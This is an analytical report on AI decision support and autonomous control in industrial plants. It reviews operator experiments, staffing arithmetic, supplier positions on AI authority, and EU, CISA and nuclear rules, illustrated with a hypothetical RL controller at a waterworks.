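Recent experiments with AI advice have the opposite limitation. The task is fairly realistic, but the operators are mostly students.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Each of the 47 participants handled three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in the methanol tank. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. In the third, participants faced a temperature fault that the control room could not fix alone, a flood of alarms and a reactor at risk of overheating.

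All participants had on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI panel that predicted a failure before the alarm, named the cause and gave short instructions. When the operator had to set a controller by hand, a reinforcement learning agent proposed an exact value, which the panel displayed only if it fell within a range calculated by a separate probabilistic model. Participants always made the change themselves.

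The group with AI support reacted sooner, recovered from the critical alarm sooner and had fewer alarms. It also followed the written procedure more closely and reported less workload. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant. The AI group scored lower for situation awareness on questionnaires and opened fewer of the detailed screens that show each part of the plant. In the third scenario, the AI group found it hard to recover the plant and to follow the suggested values precisely.

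These differences are suggestive at best. Abbas and colleagues compare scaled averages for groups of 23 and 25 participants without significance tests. They define "overall performance" by recovery time in one place and by how correctly participants stabilised the plant in another. The AI group recovered faster but scored lower on overall performance, so the score is hard to interpret. Abbas and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the system increases situation awareness, contrary to their own comparison. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, instead reports better performance and lower workload, but a tendency towards less awareness as operators rely on the advice.

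Most physiological measurements have shown no significant effect from AI support. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports on 41 participants, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, of whom 21 had AI support. With AI, pupils were 5% to 9% smaller during critical alarms (p = 0.003), which usually indicates less mental effort. Pulse rate (p = 0.15), skin temperature (p = 0.63) and the skin's electrical conductance did not differ significantly.

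The pupil result is probably weaker than its p-value suggests, because the analysis appears to treat about 91 measurements from 41 people as independent. Pupils also respond to light, and the two groups looked at different parts of the screen, so brightness could explain some of the difference. Even if the effect is real, the measurement can't distinguish a welcome drop in an overloaded operator's mental effort from a worrying drop in an operator who has stopped checking.

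All three papers describe the same simulator and come from overlapping teams, so they are best counted as one line of evidence. Abbas and colleagues also cite a separate experiment with 32 graduate students, who used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%.

The largest gap concerns automation bias. Abbas and colleagues treated the RL agent's values as optimal throughout, so their participants had little reason to reject them. Participants who strayed further from the suggested value took longer to recover, as one would expect when the suggestions are good. An experiment that included some bad suggestions would show whether the people who recover fastest also follow the bad ones.

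### One operator and eight units

Even an operator who checks every proposal perfectly needs time to do it. The following staffing example uses hypothetical figures.

One operator covers eight units. Each unit raises 1.5 requests an hour that need a decision, and a decision takes four minutes on average. That makes 12 requests an hour and 48 minutes of work, so the operator is busy 80% of the time. A manager might think this leaves a reasonable margin. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the standard formula for a simple queue gives

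average wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share) = 4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 16 minutes

The forecasts in Honeywell's pilots came 5–10 minutes before the alarms. Including the four minutes of handling, this operator would settle only about 22% of requests within five minutes and 39% within ten, so most alarms would occur before the operator had dealt with the warning.

Small changes to the workload have large effects on the wait.

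| Arrangement | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, eight units | 80% | 16 minutes |
| One operator, nine units | 90% | 36 minutes |
| Eight units, three minutes a request | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| Eight units, one request an hour each | 53% | 4.6 minutes |
| Two operators sharing eight units | 40% | 46 seconds |

With ten units, the work would equal the operator's full capacity and the queue would keep growing. Sorting requests by urgency also helps. If one in ten is urgent and the operator takes those first, urgent requests wait about three and a half minutes on average, provided the system can identify them.

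Assuming that requests arrive at random is optimistic, because a loss of cooling water could hit all eight units at once, and the last of eight simultaneous requests would wait about 28 minutes. Letting the AI system act alone in most cases and send only about a fifth as many requests would cut the average wait to 46 seconds with a single operator. However, that operator would be idle 84% of the time, in the same position as the monitor in Bainbridge's argument.

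Checking advice properly can also take longer than four minutes. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues describe the Augmented Operator, a set of advisory tools from ABB, and want operators to test an action in simulation before taking it. Conventional simulators of chemical and oil plants run only five to ten times faster than the plant. If a process takes an hour to settle, the operator waits 6 to 12 minutes for one answer, which would use up all the warning time.

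ABB's solution is a faster learned model. On the Draugen oil platform off Norway, it predicted ten minutes ahead how a change in pump speed would affect signals that can trip the equipment. This makes it possible to check advice in time, but if the advising and checking models were trained on the same plant records, they may share the same errors. Tan and colleagues report tests of the tools but no comparison of operators working with and without them.

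### Practice, displays, alarms and safe states

Bainbridge proposed several remedies, and the simplest is to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If an AI system saves 9% of a plant's energy, as BCOOLER did at the university, an hour of manual control in every 12-hour shift would only reduce the saving to about 8.25%. The bigger drawback is that an hour in calm conditions gives little practice for an emergency.

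Operators can practice on simulators. Bainbridge recommends realistic ones for training fast reactions and says quite primitive ones are enough to teach how a process behaves. Unknown faults can't be simulated, so she wants operators to learn general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

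How much practice is enough remains unclear. The formaldehyde scenarios lasted less than 20 minutes each, and most laboratory studies of automation failure test people who have been out of the loop only briefly, so they measure a loss of attention. Most of Bainbridge's argument depends on the premise that skills decay over months or years, and testing that premise requires studies that follow the same operators for that long.

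Better displays could shorten each decision, and the table shows how valuable a single minute can be. But newer displays are not always better. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared paper and digital procedures in an experiment with two groups of 23 participants. Those using paper had slightly better situation awareness and preferred it. Bainbridge had warned that if a display is so clear that operators take in the information without thinking, they may learn little about the process. She also advised keeping the main readings on directly wired instruments, in case the computer displays fail in an emergency.

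Fewer alarms would help for the same reason as fewer requests, and removing false alarms doesn't reduce operators' practice or awareness. Removing genuine ones is riskier because automatic control can already hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the controller reaches its limit. Bainbridge proposes that the system report unusual movements in the controls as well as in the process. For example, a cooling valve that slowly approaches fully open is a warning even if the temperature stays on target.

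Automatic safe states are the strongest reply because they do not need an alert operator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she thinks a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her advice fits with the engineered fallbacks that run-time assurance requires. People then matter most for failures that unfold over many minutes in plants that are expensive or dangerous to stop. A time limit on unanswered requests also helps there, but in the eight-unit example many requests would be decided by default while the company believed its operator was deciding them.

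### Who should have the final say

Suppliers of control systems disagree about how much authority to give AI. For Honeywell, Ford argues that AI can be given authority in steps. It starts by issuing warnings, so operators can see how good they are. The company then lets it act within clear boundaries, with explicit rules for what it may recommend, what it may execute and when people take precedence. Ford treats operators' trust as an engineering requirement.

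Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) argues instead that industrial AI is most valuable when it supports operators' decisions, and that taking control away from them adds unnecessary risk. It describes a virtual advisor that searches manuals and system history, answers questions in ordinary language and suggests ways to deal with computer and controller faults.

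Each company's position suits what it sells. Honeywell is turning its closed-loop work with Borouge into a product, and Emerson is promoting its advisor. Emerson also sells model predictive control, so it is very unlikely to be objecting to automatic control in general.

Ford is right to want evidence at each step, but trust in the AI is poor evidence. In the formaldehyde experiment, people who trusted the AI more reacted faster, which helps only when the advice is right. The record from an advisory period can also mislead. If operators quietly reject one recommendation in 50 because it would cause trouble, the plant's record looks clean even though the AI gave bad advice. A company would have to log the rejected advice and work out what would have happened if operators had followed it. Each step also takes away some of the operators' practice, but the steps are not equally harmful. Some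 laboratory evidence suggests that the harm starts to increase when the system begins choosing actions, before it carries any out.

That last finding also counts against Emerson, because Abbas's participants kept full control of the plant and still seemed less aware of its state when they had AI advice. This risk is probably small for an advisor that finds the right page of a manual and larger for one that recommends a setpoint, even if a person makes every change. Emerson offers no measurements to support its claim that asking questions in natural language reduces response times in abnormal situations.

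The position of a third supplier, ABB, comes closest to what Bainbridge warned about. In Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch*, ABB's Rebba expects many plants to make routine optimisation decisions automatically while operators concentrate on supervision and exceptions. He says a cautious person always leaves a safety margin, which costs money over thousands of hours, and that optimisation systems that run closer to the limits can pay for themselves within months. But running closer to the limits also leaves operators less time to respond when something goes wrong, and they will have had less practice.

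A simulator trial could test all three positions. Experienced operators would run the same plant with an advisor and with a closed-loop agent, and the researchers would insert some errors into both. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* studied people with substantial control-room expertise in a realistic replica of a power-grid control room, which shows that such a setting is available. Because of COVID restrictions, the participants worked alone, without the colleagues who might have questioned a bad recommendation in a real control room.

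## Laws, standards and official guidance

Laws bind both the suppliers and the owners of AI systems that run plants. Technical standards such as IEC 61508 are compulsory only if a law, permit or contract requires them, although a company that ignored a recognised standard would have trouble defending itself after an accident. Official guidance is not binding, and the most practical advice on AI in plants is voluntary. The EU's binding duties for high-risk AI do not start until December 2027.

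### Voluntary advice from nine agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA published a joint guide with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Under its four principles, owners should understand the risks particular to AI, check that AI suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. According to its disclaimer, every action under the guide is voluntary.

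The second principle includes asking whether an established technology would do the job. CISA illustrates this with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets numerical targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". Without a number, nobody can tell whether the system has passed. Elsewhere CISA more usefully advises comparing false alarms with the number of real events. Honeywell's published figures on alarm forecasts lack this comparison.

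False alarms are one of the main risks in the guide, because they distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. Another is model drift, for which CISA suggests updating models with new plant data and validating them in simulation before use. This should reduce drift, but each update produces a new controller with no operating record, and CISA offers no rule for weighing the reduced drift against the lack of a record. Poor explainability makes errors harder to diagnose and decisions harder to audit. CISA suggests trying tools that explain a model's decisions, but considers it an open question whether they are good enough for operational technology (OT).

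Operators who depend on AI risk losing their manual skills and missing whatever the AI misses. CISA recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, which could reveal a stuck transmitter. CISA also says that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies, but this seems optimistic for an operator who only approves recommendations.

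CISA advises owners to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. That wording allows for a controller like BCOOLER, which wrote setpoints for chillers, but doesn't specify how much control it may have. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA says safety thresholds, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state should bring in a person. It warns much more firmly against using LLMs for safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information. An LLM agent could still propose setpoints under that advice, provided something else kept the plant safe.

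CISA wants operators to be able to return every AI-enabled process to ordinary automation or manual control, with set thresholds for doing so. Adding AI creates new ways for the plant to fail, so safety procedures and incident plans need steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. Owners should test AI for effects on safety, such as delay, as they would any new equipment. Virtual controllers can speed up tests that do not depend on physical effects. Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, because if an agent works under an engineer's login, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them acted.

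According to the guide, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but this does not specify which humans. CISA tells owners to agree on roles with their suppliers beforehand. The contract should require the supplier to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and should let the plant's operator turn off AI features.

### When EU law treats AI as high-risk

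The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties for plants on "high-risk" systems. An industrial system can fall into this class as a safety component of either critical infrastructure (here meaning digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity) or a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law.

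The list of critical infrastructure omits much of heavy industry. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes natural gas refining but excludes the oil sector. An AI system running a column like C-1 in a European oil refinery would therefore not be high-risk as critical infrastructure, even if its operators had very little time to respond.

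The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the classification just by describing its controller as an energy-saving tool.

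The European Commission's draft guidelines date from May, before the amendment, and are not binding. In September the Commission still pointed to them on its web page about critical infrastructure. The draft greatly narrows the class by adding a condition that a system counts only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as a critical entity.

Human approval does not affect whether a use is on the list. According to the European Commission, a person in the loop does not change what a system is for, and a supplier cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human approval. Suppliers also cannot avoid the class by splitting a system into modules that look harmless, because the Commission assesses linked modules, including cooperating agents, as a whole.

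Whether a system acts or only informs can still matter indirectly. In the draft, an AI system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that analyses traffic flow without triggering any change is not. However, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk even if it moves no valve. The boundary of the high-risk category therefore differs from that of the digital operator definition, and some advisory systems will have more legal duties than some that write setpoints.

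### Oversight, logs and later deadlines

The AI Act requires a supplier to assess a high-risk system's risks, check the quality of its training data, test its accuracy and robustness, and document the results before selling it. The supplier must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The owner must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

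The system must record events automatically throughout its life. The supplier and the owner must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for critical infrastructure and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppliers may also keep selling new units of an existing model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. However, the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed,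 which matters for publicly owned waterworks.

### Machinery takes a separate route

The AI Act's high-risk duties would originally have applied directly to AI safety components in machines, but the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, and cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

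Machine builders will still face AI rules in the meantime, because the Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. The risk assessment it requires must cover behaviour that a machine may develop after sale. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The machine must also keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

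An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this phrase covers a network that learned in a simulator and runs with frozen parameters. Such a network does not evolve in the plant, but it is just as hard to review as one that does.

The regulation covers pumps, robots and conveyors, which have driven moving parts. A distillation column is mostly a pressure vessel, so the regulation would apply to some of its equipment but not to the column itself.

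### Standards for AI in safety functions

Existing functional safety standards give little guidance on trained models. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI as a way for software to correct faults, and recommends against it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was the two standards bodies' first joint attempt to provide it. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

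The report sorts AI technology by how well existing methods can assure it. For some technology, engineers can apply existing safety standards directly. Other technology needs additional methods, and for the rest no known set of methods is enough. The report also sorts uses of AI by their connection to the safety function. An AI controller outside that function can still affect it indirectly, for example by causing more trips.

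TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements, and a company cannot comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. In 2024, the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as a national standard, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, without adding any requirements.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to supply the requirements. They will be in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, and work on it was registered in May 2024. The second part gives guidance and, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, covers the same three uses as TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and a draft at that stage can still change a good deal. Until the series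 is finished, a supplier who wants to use a trained model in a safety function has to agree with its assessor, case by case, on what evidence is needed.

### Nuclear power

The European Commission excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from the AI Act's infrastructure category because separate treaties and laws cover nuclear equipment. Reactor operators still face restrictions on using AI, since nuclear regulators already demand far more evidence than the Act does.

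The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an AI strategic plan in 2023 that includes a scale of autonomy. AI informs a person's decision at level 1, decides under human supervision at level 3, and decides without human intervention at level 4. The NRC expects more autonomous systems to need closer regulatory scrutiny. In September 2024 it published a joint paper with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which advises developers to consider a system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The paper does not ban AI control or create new requirements, so an operator would have to justify an AI controller under existing safety rules. Both documents predate most of the plant agents described earlier, so they are better evidence of the regulators' approach than of their view of current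 systems.

Existing rules on changes would seriously hinder retraining. A US reactor operator may alter equipment described in its safety analysis without prior approval only if, among other conditions, the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. An operator can often show this for a replacement pump, but for a retrained neural network it would need to compare the failure rates of the old and new versions, which ordinary testing can seldom do when failures are rare.

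### An RL controller at a waterworks

Suppose a supplier sells a reinforcement learning (RL) controller to a European waterworks that serves a city. Every five minutes, the controller writes setpoints for the chlorine dose and mains pressure, within fixed limits and without anyone's approval.

On the Commission's reading, the controller can be high-risk only if the state has identified the waterworks as a critical entity. The high-risk requirements would therefore not apply to an identical controller at a small waterworks that the state has not identified, even though that waterworks also supplies drinking water. A waterworks does not have to disclose its status, so a supplier may not know whether the requirements apply and might build every unit to meet them.

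The controller meets the amended definition of a safety component because its failure could endanger health. Too little chlorine can let germs through, and low pressure can let dirty groundwater in through leaks. Recital 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, supports a reasonable argument against this reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as protecting it directly but not being necessary for it to function. That description fits a fire alarm much better than a controller that doses chlorine all day. The definition should carry more weight, because a recital helps interpret a law but cannot override it.

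The controller might no longer count as a safety component if the waterworks has a backup, such as a separate analyser that closes the outlet valve whenever chlorine leaves the safe range. The European Commission tells assessors to consider whether such a backup could prevent the harm. Excluding the controller on this basis makes engineering sense if the analyser has its own sensor. If the two share a sensor, a single fault could mislead both, and the legal duties would no longer apply even though the waterworks lacked an independent backup. Given these doubts, a cautious supplier would treat the controller as high-risk.

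The duties would then divide roughly as follows.

| Stage | Supplier | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess risks, test, document, declare conformity | Train and appoint overseers |
| In operation | Monitor performance, report serious incidents | Follow instructions, suspend use if it looks dangerous, tell the supplier |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging, keep logs it controls | Keep logs it controls |
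| Retraining | Reassess if the change is substantial and unplanned | Take on the supplier's duties if it makes such a change itself |

The supplier would assess its own evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists outside product law, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but, unlike a safety integrity level (SIL), sets no maximum failure rate. Reasonable evidence would include simulated sensor faults, tests on real control hardware, and several months in advisory mode with a record of every recommendation that operators rejected.

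The Act also allows a high-risk system to be tested in real conditions before it goes on sale, if the authorities have approved the test plan. One condition is that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A chlorine dose can be reversed only until the water leaves the waterworks, so a test would need a storage tank between the dosing point and the city, or a person approving each dose.

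The waterworks would want to log the sensor readings, the proposed setpoint, the setpoint after clipping, any override and the model version. Six months of logs would cover about 52,560 decisions and, at 200 eight-byte numbers per decision, take up about 84 megabytes, so there is little reason to delete them as soon as the law allows. Diagnosing a fault that appears only in cold water might require two winters of records.

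Retraining is the hardest part to manage. The Act lets a supplier describe future changes in its original assessment, and changes that fit the description do not count as substantial. A supplier might plan to retrain monthly on the same sensors, keep the same setpoint limits, and release a new version only if it passes a fixed set of simulated upsets. Adding a sensor or widening the chlorine setpoint limits would fall outside that plan, so it would require a new assessment if it affected compliance or changed the controller's purpose.

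Monthly retraining could therefore be legal but leave very little evidence about the version in use, because each version would run for only about 720 hours. By the 3/n rule, a month without failure is compatible with a rate of one failure every ten days, so most of the evidence would have to come from the simulated upsets.

Responsibility can also move to the owner. Suppose the waterworks buys software that schedules pumps to save electricity and poses no danger if it fails, then later lets it set the chlorine dose. The waterworks then becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. The European Parliament and Council now require the original supplier to give the waterworks documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. When regulators decide what the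 product was for, however, a general clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the supplier's marketing promotes them, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

### What the rules leave to judgment

Several of the most important decisions have no numerical threshold, including what accuracy is "appropriate", how good a backup must be, and when a design change is "significant". Retraining, for example, is hard to classify because it can change what the controller does in an emergency, yet an engineer might say the design has not changed because the network's structure, inputs and outputs stay the same.

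This ambiguity could also cause problems for older systems. If retraining counts as a significant change, an owner whose controller predates December 2027 can avoid the new duties by never retraining it, even as the plant becomes less like the data the controller was trained on. If retraining does not count, the owner can replace the controller's learned behaviour every month and remain exempt. Regulators could reduce the problem by judging each change by how much it alters the controller's actions in a fixed set of tests.

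The rules also rely on human oversight more than the experiments with operators justify. A waterworks could have a trained overseer, a stop button and perfect logs, and still have nobody able to diagnose a bad chlorine reading in time. Inspectors can check that the button is installed much more easily than they can check whether someone would press it.

The existence of these rules doesn't show that they reduce accidents. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar plants with and without the rules, or the same plants before and after. They can't yet do this for the high-risk duties, which have not begun. The Act's incident reports may eventually help, since suppliers will have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. But if the analyser closes the outlet valve in time and the city has enough water in storage,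 there may be no serious incident to report, so the waterworks should count those closures itself.
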